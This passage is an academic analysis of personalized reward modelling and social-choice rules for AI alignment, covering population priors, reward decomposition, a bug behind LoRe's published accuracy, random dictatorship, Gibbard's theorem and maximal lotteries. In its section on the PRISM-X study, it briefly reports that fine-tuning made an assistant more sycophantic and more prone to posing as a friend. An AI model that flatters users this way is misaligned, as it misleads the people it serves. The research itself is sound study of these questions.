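The maximum is at θ = 0, where the feature measures directness alone. The ten users get a weight of zero, so the model predicts their choices no better than chance. It would do no better for a new user with their taste, however many comparisons that user made, because the developer has frozen the feature. A second feature would solve the problem for these ten, but not for a smaller group with a third taste.

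The result also depends on whether the developer gives equal weight to each comparison or to each user. Suppose the ninety supply five comparisons each and the ten supply fifty each. A loss summed over comparisons gives directness a total weight of 450 and sourcing 500, so the feature measures sourcing and the ninety get nothing. Averaging within each user before summing, as Bose and colleagues do in LoRe, makes the feature measure directness again. Real systems have more features and minimize a different measure of error, but their developers face the same choice. Shared adapters have a similar limit, since every user's correction in Liu and colleagues' method must lie within the few directions the common matrix allows.

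Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated three groups of twenty raters, who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. A single reward model predicted 56% of one group's choices correctly but only about 40% of each of the others', which is worse than chance. Training a separate model for each of three clusters raised the figures to 64%, 69% and 73%. The paper attributes the single model's uneven accuracy to the majority's larger share of the data. But the groups were the same size and had similar numbers of prompts, so most of the gap must have another cause.

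### The pull towards the population

Regularization is easiest to analyse when a user's taste is a single number. Suppose Ben gives n ratings of how much better a direct answer is than one with caveats. The ratings are x₁, …, xₙ, their mean is x̄, and the average taste in the population is M. The developer chooses the estimate m of Ben's taste that minimizes

Σⱼ (xⱼ − m)² + k(m − M)²

The sum measures how badly m fits Ben's ratings, and the other term penalizes distance from the population. The number k is the strength of the prior. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so n(m − x̄) + k(m − M) = 0, which gives

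m = n/(n + k) · x̄ + k/(n + k) · M

The population's average therefore counts as much as k additional ratings from Ben.

Now suppose 90% of users have a true taste of +1 and 10%, including Ben, have a true taste of −1, so the population mean is 0.8. Let k be 10, and let Ben's ratings average −1.

- With 5 ratings, the estimate is (5/15)(−1) + (10/15)(0.8) = +0.2.
- With 100 ratings, it is (100/110)(−1) + (10/110)(0.8) ≈ −0.84.

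After five ratings, the assistant still gives Ben direct answers, although his own ratings favour caveats. He needs more than eight ratings before the estimate becomes negative.

The developer has a good reason to accept this. Suppose the noise in a single rating has a variance of 3.6. The variance of true tastes between users is 0.36, so the average squared error is lowest at k = 3.6 / 0.36 = 10. The table shows the errors.

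| Ratings per user | Estimate | Majority | Minority | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Own ratings only | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 5 | k = 10 | 0.10 | 1.52 | 0.24 |
| 100 | Own ratings only | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| 100 | k = 10 | 0.030 | 0.057 | 0.033 |

With five ratings, the prior cuts the average error to a third and more than doubles the minority's.

Reward models apply the same pull to lists of weights. In variational preference learning, the penalty that pulls users towards a common centre can contribute to posterior collapse. A developer can reduce the harm to minorities by pulling users towards several typical profiles instead. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* does this, and replacing its profiles with a single centre lowered accuracy from 95.3% to 91.7% on PersonalLLM's simulated users and from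 61.8% to 60.2% on PRISM. Users with a rare taste benefit only if enough people share it to produce a profile nearby.

### One base model for everyone

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a personalized assistant on the PRISM data, starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to general preferences. Each user had their own weights, which mixed a shared set of learned vectors into ten vectors placed before each prompt. All users shared the rest of the model.

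Fine-tuning on PRISM, with or without the personal vectors, made the assistant more sycophantic and more likely to present itself as a friend. An AI grader scored these traits 0.50 and 0.63 points higher on ten-point scales. Participants tended to reward both traits, but for a user who dislikes flattery, only the ten personal vectors can counteract the change in the shared weights.

The base model also limits which responses a reward model can score differently. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which two responses differ, but the network records only a property they share. Any reward computed from that property is the same for both, so the model predicts a 50–50 split, although two thirds of people prefer one of them. Personal weights can't fix this, because they act on the same property.

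Their theory concerns pooled rewards, for which a more detailed representation can also expose cycles in the group's preferences that no single set of scores can fit. In their experiments, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A personal reward model avoids this problem as long as each person's own preferences are free of cycles, so it could make better use of a detailed representation.

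### Separating shared and personal tastes

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, measured how much the personal part of a reward model contributes. They write user u's reward as

r(x, y, u) = e(x, y) · V(w̄ + δᵤ)

Here e(x, y) is the list of 4,096 numbers that a frozen reward model uses to represent a response, and V defines the shared features. All users share the weights w̄, and δᵤ is the difference between user u's weights and w̄. Setting every δᵤ to zero leaves one reward model for the whole population, so comparing its accuracy with the full model's shows how much accuracy the personal terms add.

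The training objective adds up the errors on all comparisons, so users count in proportion to their data. It also includes two penalties:

λ_pop ‖Vw̄‖² + λ_δ · (1/N) Σᵤ ‖Vδᵤ‖²

N is the number of users. The first penalty limits the size of the shared reward, and the second pulls each user towards the population. The weights can be negative, unlike LoRe's.

The researchers used two datasets, Community Alignment and PRISM. Community Alignment comes from a study of 15,000 people in five countries. The researchers took 200 of its users, each with at least 50 usable comparisons in English, and the median user had 225. PRISM supplied 1,029 users with roughly a tenth as much data each.

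On Community Alignment, the pretrained reward model predicted 64.0% of choices correctly and the decomposition 67.0%. Removing the personal terms lowered accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, with an uncertainty of 0.19 points, so the shared direction accounted for the whole three-point gain. On PRISM, a direction fitted to one user predicted that user's choices about as well as a direction fitted to another user did.

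The personal terms gave no benefit at any of the nine strengths of the personal penalty that the researchers tested, so an excessive pull towards the population probably doesn't explain this result. With no penalty, the personal terms contributed −0.0012, with an uncertainty of 0.0024. They also didn't help the 141 users with at least 200 comparisons or the 37 with at least 250.

The individual adjustments did no better with new users. The researchers fitted the model to 140 people, froze the features and the shared weights, and learned only δᵤ for each of the other 60. The population direction alone predicted 66.6% of the new users' choices. Adding δᵤ lowered this to 65.4% after five comparisons, 65.5% after ten, 66.3% after 25 and 66.1% after 50.

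The population direction worked well for new users in the same dataset but not across datasets. The direction fitted to PRISM predicted 59.8% of choices on Community Alignment, while the pretrained model predicted 63.6%. The shared term therefore depends heavily on which people the developer asks and what they talk about.

### Planted preferences

Finding no personal tastes in the real datasets could mean that the method cannot detect them. To check this, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 simulated users who judged a common pool of 1,200 responses. The users' tastes differed so much that in 37% of the pairs, each response was preferred by at least one user. A user's own fitted direction was on average 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's, whereas the difference in the real datasets was about zero. In one run, personal directions predicted 91% of choices, compared with 52%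 for a single direction for everyone.

LoRe's rule against negative weights also put it at a disadvantage on this population. With one feature, LoRe scored 51% and the decomposition scored 89%. LoRe needed a second feature to reach 89%.

Another check used PRISM's real responses but replaced users' existing preference along one direction with an artificial one, which was positive for half of the users and negative for the rest. With 15 comparisons per user, accuracy was 54% without the artificial preference and 83% with it. PRISM therefore has enough data per user to reveal a preference of this kind.

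But the planted taste was strong. Even at the weaker of the two strengths tested, it was half the size of a typical difference between two responses' representations. Eldagla and colleagues accept that weaker preferences, or ones the network represents differently, could have escaped detection. Even when tastes were clear-cut, the method matched only about half of the 60 simulated users to their own planted direction.

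### The error behind LoRe's published accuracy

Eldagla and colleagues could not reproduce LoRe's published accuracy, including the 71.0% on PRISM. They found that the released code stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected response as a list. This put brackets and quotation marks around the rejected responses, so a reward model could identify the chosen response from the punctuation. The code also used an unrelated set of internal weights as its reference for the pretrained model's reward.

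After the researchers corrected the formatting, LoRe's accuracy on new comparisons fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained model. The LoRe team indicated in private correspondence that the formatting bug had affected the published figures. On Community Alignment, the corrected LoRe scored 3.2 points below the pretrained model. It had largely memorized its training choices, predicting 99.5% of them but 61% of new ones.

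It is still unclear how the bug produced the published comparison, because a pooled model trained on the same files could have exploited the brackets too, yet Bose and colleagues reported only 62.5% for theirs. Even so, the published lead over pooled training on PRISM is no longer good evidence for personalization. The independent rerun in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* also found no lead.

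### Why the personal terms added nothing

People may disagree less than advocates of personalization assume. Dong and colleagues found that at least 30% of users dissented from the majority on 98% of comparisons in P-SOUPS, where personalization helped greatly, but on only 27% in Reddit TL;DR, where it hardly helped. PRISM is harder to judge because participants wrote their own prompts and rarely evaluated the same responses. Having participants write their own prompts may also help the pooled model. As Kirk and colleagues point out, people with different tastes may ask different questions, and a pooled model can learn which answers suit which questions without knowing who is asking.

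Noise could also hide real disagreement. Participants in PRISM-X rated four assistants and then ranked them after the same conversations. They ranked their highest-rated assistant first only 69% of the time, and the two orderings agreed on roughly 78% of pairs. If ratings and rankings were independent measurements of the same taste, with the same chance of error on every pair, a model that captured that taste perfectly would match either of them about 88% of the time. The decomposition reached 67% on Community Alignment. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests considerable room for improvement despite the noise. A better pooled model might achieve some of that improvement. Changing tastes are a less likely explanation, since 92% of the participants agreed that what they had written two years earlier about their wishes for AI still held.

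The tastes may also be real but absent from the embeddings, or present in a form that a weighted sum cannot capture. Eldagla and colleagues used a frozen reward model trained to predict what people in general prefer, and such training would do little to make it represent qualities that people disagree about. The same problem would also explain why refitting a pooled model's last layer to each user did not help in Barreto and colleagues' experiments. The PRISM control cannot rule this explanation out, because the researchers planted the taste directly in the embeddings as a linear direction. *Personalized RewardBench* reports that how much a user's profile helps a reward model depends on the base model.

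However, the embeddings probably don't conceal much disagreement. Ryan and colleagues' written personas, which don't rely on linear features, added only about half a point to a pooled reward model's accuracy. The variational method that retrained its whole network gained 1.7 points over pooled training on PRISM. Gains of this size are compatible with a mixture of modest disagreement, noise and unsuitable embeddings, and the existing experiments can't show how much each contributes.

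### What real users gained

PRISM-X offers the most direct evidence that personal data can help. Two years after supplying their preferences, 530 of PRISM's participants talked with four assistants without knowing which was which. On a 100-point scale, they rated the assistant trained on everyone's pooled preferences 4.3 points above the original Llama model, and the personalized one 5.8 points above it. Personalization therefore added only 1.46 points, and about three quarters of the personalized assistant's improvement came from pooled data.

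Participants preferred the personalized assistant's opening response in 31.8% of trials and the pooled assistant's in 28.5%. Their final rankings of the two did not differ significantly. Fine-tuning also made responses longer, which people tended to like. Adjusting for length reduced both assistants' advantages over the original model, but the personalized assistant's shrank less and remained clear. This suggests that the personal vectors did more than make the answers longer.

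The large gains in other studies come mostly from simulated users, which predict individuals' preferences poorly. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant using that person's profile. Even when given the participant's real conversations, it picked that person's favourite assistant only 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

### Sharing information and trading off interests

A defender of personalization can reply that learning from other users is not the kind of aggregation that personalization is meant to avoid. A personalized reward model uses Ben's comparisons as evidence about what Ana is likely to want, and the resulting scores serve only Ana, whereas an election counts Ben's preference because the result has to serve him too. If Ana later supplies enough evidence that her tastes differ from Ben's, his tastes stop affecting her scores.

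The reply holds when other people's data make some users' estimates better and nobody's worse. For example, everyone's comparisons can help a model recognize a clear explanation, even if users differ in how much they value clarity. The reply also holds for the pull towards the population average once a user has supplied enough data. With k = 10 and 10,000 ratings, that average has a weight of 0.1%.

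The reply fails when a setting helps some users at the expense of others. With five ratings each, raising k from 0 to 10 reduced the majority's error from 0.72 to 0.10 and increased the minority's from 0.72 to 1.52. Choosing k to minimize the average error gives a majority nine times as large nine times as much weight, even if the developer regards the choice as purely statistical. More ratings from Ben would eventually correct his estimate, but more ratings would not help a user whose taste the shared features leave out. The developer can add features, but each one makes the others harder to estimate from the same data.

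Unlike ideal personalization, sharing also gives users a reason to behave strategically. With a shared feature and a loss summed over comparisons, the ten users who want sources can submit more comparisons so that the feature represents their preference instead of that of the other ninety. Weighting each user equally prevents this, but then the model learns a feature for a taste only if enough users share it.

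## Random dictatorship as a rule for choosing

Under random dictatorship, submitting extra comparisons gains a user nothing, provided the developer fixes everyone's chances in advance. The developer gives each person i a probability λᵢ, with the probabilities adding up to one, then draws one person and does what that person most prefers. Response y wins with probability

P(y) = the sum of λᵢ over everyone whose favourite is y

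With equal chances, this is the share of people who put y first, which gives the 60/40 split in the running example.

### How often to draw

The developer can draw one person permanently, or draw again for each conversation or each question. Drawing once carries very different risks from drawing for every question, although Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that the two have the same expected effect on each user.

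Suppose one of the forty users who want caveats asks 100 questions, spread evenly over ten conversations. The last column of the table shows the chance that a person with dangerous aims decides at least one of the 100 answers, assuming one person in a hundred has such aims.

| When the developer draws | Answers with caveats (average ± standard deviation) | Chance of never getting caveats | Chance that the dangerous person decides an answer |
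|---|---|---|---|
| Once for good | 40 ± 49 | 60% | 1% |
| Once per conversation | 40 ± 15 | 0.6% | 10% |
| Once per question | 40 ± 5 | practically zero | 63% |

Frequent draws protect users from always losing. But if a single bad answer could do irreversible harm, frequent draws also make that harm likely at some point.

Frequent draws can also produce combinations that nobody wants. Suppose sixty users want to travel by train and stay in the city, and forty want to drive and stay in the country. If the assistant draws a user separately for the transport and the hotel, 48% of plans will combine one group's transport with the other group's hotel. Wojtowicz and colleagues' equivalence doesn't cover this case because their model adds up welfare question by question. Drawing once per conversation avoids such mismatches within a conversation and still lets most minorities' preferences decide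 some conversations.

### Gibbard's theorem

Random dictatorship owes its special status to a theorem about rules that turn people's rankings into a probability for each option. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, credits this result to Hugo Sonnenschein. It has four conditions:

- There are at least three options.
- Each person may submit any ranking without ties.
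- The rule is strategyproof. Whatever utilities lie behind a person's true ranking, no false ranking gives that person a higher expected utility.
- The rule is unanimous. If everybody ranks the same option first, that option is certain to win.

Every rule that meets these conditions is a random dictatorship, with some fixed set of probabilities λᵢ. (Gibbard assumes something slightly stronger than unanimity, namely that an option never wins if everybody prefers some other option to it, but the proof also works with unanimity.)

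Honesty is optimal under the lottery. Ben's ballot matters only if the draw picks him, and then he gets whatever he ranked first, so he should rank his true favourite first. With a hundred equally likely people, a false first choice would only move one percentage point of probability from the option he likes best to one he likes less. The lower places on his ballot have no effect, so ranking a rival's favourite last, which worked against the Borda count, achieves nothing here.

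Showing that no other rule will do is harder. Gibbard proves that every strategyproof rule is a random mixture of simpler rules, in each of which either only one person's ballot can affect the result or only two options, fixed in advance, can win. For example, a developer could draw two responses at random and hold a majority vote between them. This is strategyproof, and in the running example it would choose the direct answer two thirds of the time and moderate caveats one third. But if all hundred users had the same favourite among the three responses, the draw would leave it out a third of the time. Unanimity therefore rules out any mixture that includes a fixed pair. It also requires each single-person rule to choose that person's favourite, because everyone might share that favourite and no one else's ballot can affect the result.

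Barbera (1977), in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, proves that a unanimous rule that leaves too little to chance is either open to manipulation or an ordinary dictatorship. This is an obstacle for a developer who wants to use less randomness, perhaps by voting first and drawing lots only to break ties. Asking people how strongly they feel doesn't help either, because Aanund Hylland extended the theorem to rules that use reported utilities as well as rankings.

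The conditions allow some exceptions. With only two options, majority voting is strategyproof and unanimous. If preferences follow a single scale, as they do with caveats in the running example, choosing the median user's favourite is also strategyproof. Wojtowicz and colleagues find more strategyproof rules when everyone's utility is a weighted sum of the same features.

Ties cause a different problem, since most users will be indifferent between some responses. *Rolling the Dice* (Brandt, 2017) describes the usual extension, in which the developer puts people in a random order. The first person narrows the options to their tied favourites, the next person narrows those to their own favourites, and so on. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no extension to tied preferences is both strategyproof and efficient, even under a much weaker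 definition of strategyproofness. An efficient rule never picks a lottery when the rankings alone show that another lottery would be at least as good for everybody and better for somebody.

Gibbard considered random dictatorship unattractive and called all mixtures of the two simple kinds "grossly defective" ways for a community to decide. In his view, the theorem showed how much a group would have to give up to prevent manipulation. Brandt reads the theorem more favourably, because a lottery with equal chances is much fairer than a fixed dictator.

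### The case for drawing lots

Political theorists have defended the same rule, under the name of lottery voting, for reasons that have little to do with manipulation. *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting* (Amar, 1984) proposes electing legislators by drawing one ballot in each district. A candidate with 40% of the votes would have a 40% chance of winning instead of none. Amar is mainly concerned with groups that lose nearly every vote, such as poor and black Americans, but the method would also help scattered ideological minorities such as libertarians and socialists. Judges would have less need to decide which minorities deserve special protection, because every group's chance of winning would be proportional to its votes.

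Amar (1995), in *Lottery Voting*, considers the method workable only for choosing representatives, not for deciding issues directly. A single draw can give an odd result, but Amar points out that the law of averages makes the legislature as a whole representative. An assistant benefits from the same averaging if it draws a person for every question, but not if it draws one person permanently.

Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, extends the idea to decisions on issues. Under lottery voting, a randomly drawn ballot decides the outcome, so each voter has the same chance of being decisive and an option's chance of winning is proportional to its support. Saunders imagines a society in which three quarters of the people always put economy first and one quarter always put beauty first. Majority rule gives the minority nothing, however many decisions come up.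 Tossing a coin between the options would give them half the decisions, which is too many for a quarter of the population. Lottery voting gives them a quarter on average.

This fairness means that people get their way less often in total than under majority rule. Suppose eight people face eight decisions, and the same five always disagree with the same three. If we count one unit each time a person gets their way, majority rule produces 40 units, all of which go to the five. Proportional shares produce 34, with the five getting their way five times each and the three getting theirs three times each. A lottery delivers these shares only on average, and there is a 2% chance that the three lose all eight decisions.

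The drawbacks of random dictatorship can be worth accepting when the same people would otherwise always lose. Saunders accepts that majority rule may well be better when majorities shift from one question to the next, since everyone can then expect to win more often than they lose. Saunders also thinks lotteries suit decisions with low stakes and no terrible options. Many disagreements about an assistant's style fit that description, and some users' tastes repeatedly put them in the minority.

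Saunders adds that a lottery gives people more reason to persuade each other. A minority that grows from 10% to 20% doubles its chance of winning, but would still lose a majority vote.

Another advantage of random dictatorship is that it requires only each person's favourite option, not a comparison of how strong different people's preferences are. Maximizing total welfare requires knowing whether Ana's gain exceeds Ben's loss, which pairwise comparisons often cannot show. Saunders connects this with a debate in ethics about whether to save one person or five others. The philosopher John Taurek proposed tossing a coin, so that all six people have an equal chance. Others have proposed a weighted lottery that gives the five a five-sixths chance, so that each person's claim counts without anyone adding up the value of lives.

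### Compromises that never win

Suppose Ana's favourite response is A and Ben's is B. Each values their own favourite at 1, the other's at 0, and a compromise, C, at 0.9. If random dictatorship is equally likely to pick Ana or Ben to decide, each gets 0.5 on average. It never chooses C, which would give them both 0.9, because C is nobody's favourite.

Both would do better if they agreed to report C as their favourite, but neither has a reason to keep the agreement. The table gives their average payoffs, with Ana's first.

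| | Ben reports B | Ben reports C |
|---|---|---|
| Ana reports A | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.95, 0.45 |
| Ana reports C | 0.45, 0.95 | 0.9, 0.9 |

Ana gains 0.05 by naming her true favourite whatever Ben does, and the same is true for Ben. They are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, where the incentive to be honest keeps them from a compromise that would leave both better off.

Gibbard uses an example of this kind to prove that, with three or more options, ordinary dictatorships are the only strategyproof rules that never pick a lottery when everyone would prefer another. Unequal groups can face the same problem. In the running example, everyone would prefer a response with one short caveat to the lottery if the sixty valued it above 0.6 and the forty above 0.4.

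The objection applies only when a good compromise exists. Saunders notes that people may consider a small budget that achieves nothing worse than either fully funding a project or not funding it at all. Similarly, a medium-length explanation may be too long for a user in a hurry and too short for a student. If Ana and Ben valued C at only 0.3, both would prefer the lottery to C.

### Strong interests and extreme aims

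The lottery ignores how strongly users care, so a small group with a great deal at stake usually loses to a large group with very little. Suppose an assistant must decide whether its recipes should mention allergens. Ninety-five users find the warnings slightly tedious and would gain 1 unit each without them. Five users have allergies and would lose 100 units each. Leaving the warnings out therefore produces a net loss of 405 units (95 − 500 = −405). Random dictatorship leaves them out 95% of the time, for an average loss of about 385 units. Majority rule does slightly worse because it never includes them. If the assistant draws again for every recipe, the five users will sometimes see warnings, but they can't rely on them.

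Such losses have no fixed limit, because the five could have a thousand times more at stake without anybody's favourite changing. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the distortion of random dictatorship is unbounded when utilities are weighted sums of features.

The draw may also pick someone whose aims are extreme. If one person in a hundred wants something that would harm everyone else by 1,000 units, each draw has an expected harm of about ten units per person, far more than is at stake in most disagreements about tone or length. Majority rule prevents this as long as the extremists are a minority.

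Saunders replies that an extremist victory is wrong because the policy is unjust, and that the policy would be just as unjust if a majority wanted it. On this view, basic rights should limit which policies can win under any voting rule. The reply is reasonable, but it requires somebody to decide which options are unacceptable before the draw.

### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery picks an option at random, with probabilities chosen so that no rival beats it on average in head-to-head majority votes. This means that for every rival y, the average of the options' majority margins over y, weighted by their probabilities, is at least zero. John von Neumann's minimax theorem, a result about two-player games, implies that such a lottery always exists.

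Brandt gives an example with five voters, two of whom rank the options ABC, two BCA and one CAB. A beats B by one vote, B beats C by three, and C beats A by one, so the majorities form a cycle. Random dictatorship gives A, B and C probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The maximal lottery gives them 60%, 20% and 20%. Its expected margin against B, for example, is zero, because it has a 60% chance of picking A, which beats B by one vote, and a 20% chance of picking C, which loses to B by three.

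If one option beats every other head to head, the maximal lottery always chooses it. In the running example, the direct answer beats both rivals by 60 votes to 40, so the forty never get their favourite. Halpern and colleagues cover Nash learning from human feedback, a method that trains directly on head-to-head preferences. It trains toward the same kind of equilibrium, so it may also never give a permanent minority its favourite.

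A maximal lottery can find some compromises that random dictatorship misses. Suppose 40 users rank A first, 40 rank B first and 20 rank C first, and everyone in the two larger groups ranks C second. C beats both A and B by 60 votes to 40, so the maximal lottery always chooses it. If users in the two larger groups value their own favourite at 1, C at 0.9 and the other group's favourite at 0, they get 0.9 instead of the average of 0.58 they would get under random dictatorship. With only two equal camps, however, every head-to-head vote is a tie, so any lottery is maximal and the rule does not favour C.

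Maximal lotteries also reward dishonesty. In the five-voter example, suppose the voter who ranks the options CAB values C at 1, A at 0.9 and B at 0. An honest ballot gives this voter 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74 on average. If the voter reports ACB instead, A beats both rivals and wins for certain, which gives the voter 0.9. Brandt, Lederer and Romen note in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* that Gibbard's work implies no strategyproof rule can always choose an option that beats every other head to head.

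With only two options, a maximal lottery follows the majority, so it satisfies more people on average than random dictatorship, as in the earlier 51/49 example. Brandt points out that random dictatorship gives the minority a chance, but it may impose a result that most people oppose and may resist. This matters less when the group can divide something, such as time or money, in proportion to the lottery's probabilities.

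### Guarantees when preferences are distances

Random dictatorship has much better guarantees if each person and each option has a position in some space, and people prefer options that are closer to them. Researchers then measure a rule's distortion as the expected total distance from people to the chosen option, divided by the smallest total distance for any option, in the worst case.

*Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences* (2015) proves that the distortion of random dictatorship with n voters is at most 3 − 2/n. A simple example can come arbitrarily close to this limit. Options X and Y are two units apart. Ninety-nine voters are at X, and one is almost halfway between the options but slightly closer to Y. The voters' total distance is about 1 unit from X and 199 from Y. Random dictatorship chooses Y with probability 0.01, so the expected total distance from the chosen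 option is about 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 199 = 2.98. The rule gives the lone voter the same chance of deciding the outcome as everyone else, even though that voter has almost no preference between the options.

Rules without randomness cannot guarantee less than 3, so the lottery is slightly better than all of them in the worst case. It also uses very little information. *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting* (2019) reports that when voters name only their first choice among m options, no rule can guarantee less than 3 − 2/m, which is about 2.33 for three options. The paper gives a rule that reaches this limit, and when there are many options, that rule uses random dictatorship most of the time. By Gibbard's theorem, a unanimous rule that improves on random dictatorship in this way cannot be strategyproof.

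Full rankings allow better guarantees, and maximal lotteries have been central to recent progress. For years, the guarantees of all known randomized rules approached 3 as the number of voters or options grew. *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (2023) achieved 2.753 by mixing maximal lotteries with another rule, and later mixtures reached 2.5. *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, 2026) proves the bound in its title, using lotteries that limit how often voters prefer any single rival to their favourite among several options drawn from the lottery. No rule that uses only rankings can do better than about 2.1126, so there is little room for further improvement.

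These figures depend on the assumption that preferences are distances, which excludes the worst cases described above. If Ana and Ben each stand exactly at their favourite, one unit apart, no compromise can be 0.1 units from both of them, because the route from Ana to Ben through it would be only 0.2 units long. Distances also put everyone's dissatisfaction on a common scale and limit how much a minority can have at stake compared with the majority. If each voter's utilities can instead be any values that add up to one, Shah reports that the best possible distortion grows with the square root of the number of options, even with randomness. Tastes in length or formality may behave roughly like distances, but the value of an allergen warning to someone with an allergy does not.

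### Does a lottery avoid aggregation?

Random dictatorship avoids aggregation in one sense, because every result is some person's actual favourite. Nobody averages tastes, weighs one user's gain against another's loss or ranks the options for the group. Random dictatorship therefore meets the objection that pooled training can produce a blend no user wanted, at least if the developer draws a new user rarely enough to avoid mismatched answers.

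But random dictatorship is still aggregation in the broader sense of turning several people's differing preferences into one choice. It takes everyone's favourites and returns a lottery whose probabilities depend on all of them. If ten of the sixty changed their minds, the direct answer's chance would fall from 60% to 50%. When the developer draws for each question, about 60% of the answers users receive are direct. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, under idealized conditions, pooled training has the same expected effect as a lottery over the people who supplied the comparisons.

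This broader sense is more useful for judging the proposal because it highlights decisions that the draw leaves open, such as how to set the weights. Suppose the sixty each ask one question a day and the forty each ask three. Weighting users equally gives the direct answer a 60% chance, but weighting questions equally gives it only 33%, because the forty ask 120 of the 180 questions. Either choice can be strategyproof in Gibbard's sense if the developer fixes the weights in advance, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one to the other. If the weights change as people ask more questions, users can gain influence by asking questions they don't need answered.

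The developer also has to decide who enters the draw, which responses people may choose, and how long each result lasts. Drawing lots to settle these questions would require another list of participants and another set of weights.

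## Random dictatorship as a way to train and run a model

A developer could run a random dictatorship literally by training a model for each person and picking one at random to answer each question. Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a framework to explain why a single model that samples its answers can replace this lottery, and when training on everyone's pooled data produces such a model.

### Adding up what a model does to each person

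In their framework, a model chooses between two responses to each query. Each person's utility from a response is a weighted sum of its features, as in the reward-feature model. The model has its own feature weights, θ. If α lists the differences between the two responses' features, the model gives the first response with probability σ(θ·α), where θ·α is the weighted sum of those differences and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

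Suppose Ana and Ben share an assistant that receives two queries equally often and can answer each one directly or with caveats. The direct answer always scores one unit higher on directness than the answer with caveats. It is one unit more accurate for the first query and one unit less accurate for the second. Ana gains 1 from each unit of directness, Ben loses 1, and both gain 0.9 from each unit of accuracy.

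| | Ana's gain from the direct answer | Ben's gain from the direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| First query | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 | −1 + 0.9 = −0.1 |
| Second query | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 | −1 − 0.9 = −1.9 |

Both times, therefore, Ana prefers the direct answer and Ben prefers the one with caveats, although they value accuracy equally and each values it almost as much as style.

Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare relative to a model that tosses a coin between the two responses. A model's impact is the extra amount of each feature that it delivers, on average, compared with the coin toss:

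ψ(θ) = average over queries of α · (σ(θ·α) − ½)

If the assistant gives the direct answer with probability p₁ to the first query and p₂ to the second, its impact is ½(p₁ + p₂ − 1) units of directness and ½(p₁ − p₂) units of accuracy. A person's welfare is the sum of these two numbers, each multiplied by the person's weight for that feature. Even with a million queries, two numbers would be enough to calculate anyone's welfare, as long as people cared about only two features.

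| Assistant's behaviour | Directness | Accuracy | Ana's welfare | Ben's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always direct | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Always caveats | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always the more accurate answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Always the less accurate answer | 0 | −0.5 | −0.45 | −0.45 |

On a graph, these four impacts are the corners of a diamond that contains every impact the assistant could have. With more features and queries, the diamond becomes a many-sided solid, still centred on the coin toss. The paper's main theorem is that every point inside corresponds to exactly one setting of the model's weights, leaving aside features on which the responses never differ. Points on the surface require certainty about some query. Finite weights can't achieve that, because σ never reaches 0 or 1, but large enough weights come as close as the developer likes.

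### Replacing the lottery with one model

A lottery that draws Ana with probability 0.6 and Ben with probability 0.4 gives the direct answer 60% of the time to both queries. Its expected impact is 0.1 units of directness and no accuracy, so Ana's welfare is 0.1 and Ben's is −0.1. A single model gives the same answers at the same rates if it puts a weight of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, on directness and none on accuracy, even though both users want accuracy.

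This works for any random dictatorship. Each person's ideal impact lies in the solid of possible impacts, and the solid is convex, so any weighted average of these ideals lies in it too. A single model can therefore match the lottery's impact exactly if the average is inside the solid, or approximate it if the average is on the surface. The average is on the surface when everybody agrees about a query. The lottery then never gives the response they all reject, but a model that scores this response 5 points lower than the alternative still gives it 0.7% of the time.

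The single model doesn't always match the lottery on individual queries. Suppose responses differ only in directness, by one unit for the first query and two for the second. The lottery gives the direct answer to each query 60% of the time. A model with one weight can't do this, because it favours directness more strongly when the difference is larger. With a weight of 0.244, it gives the direct answer to 56% of first queries and 62% of second ones. This gives the same average directness as the lottery, so Ana and Ben's expected welfare is also the same.

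Random dictatorship remains strategyproof in this setting. A person's report affects the outcome only by favouring one response for each query. Because welfare adds up across queries, voting honestly on one query never worsens the result on another. The same argument applies to a majority vote on each query, or to any other rule under which extra support never lowers a response's chance of being chosen and a unanimous choice always wins. Gibbard's theorem doesn't exclude these rules, because weighted sums of features can't produce every ranking of the outcomes.

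Honesty can come with a large loss of welfare, though. Always giving the more accurate answer would give Ana and Ben a welfare of 0.45 each. Under the 60/40 lottery, their total welfare is zero, as it would be with any other probabilities, so the distortion is infinite. The proof that distortion is unbounded uses the same kind of population, in which strong opposing tastes cancel out and leave a shared taste that the lottery fails to satisfy. This is again the problem of the compromise that never wins, but here the compromise is a pattern of answers rather than a single response.

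The unbounded ratio may be less serious in practice than it sounds, because the ratio becomes very large whenever a rule does about as well as a coin toss. The paper also bounds the absolute loss, which is small if everyone's feature weights are close to the average.

### Pooled training as a lottery over labelers

Pooled training has the same expected impact as a lottery that, for each query, draws one of the people who labeled it and copies that person's choice. This follows because impact is defined by the average features of the chosen responses, and at the best fit, that average must be the same for the model's choices as for the labelers' choices.

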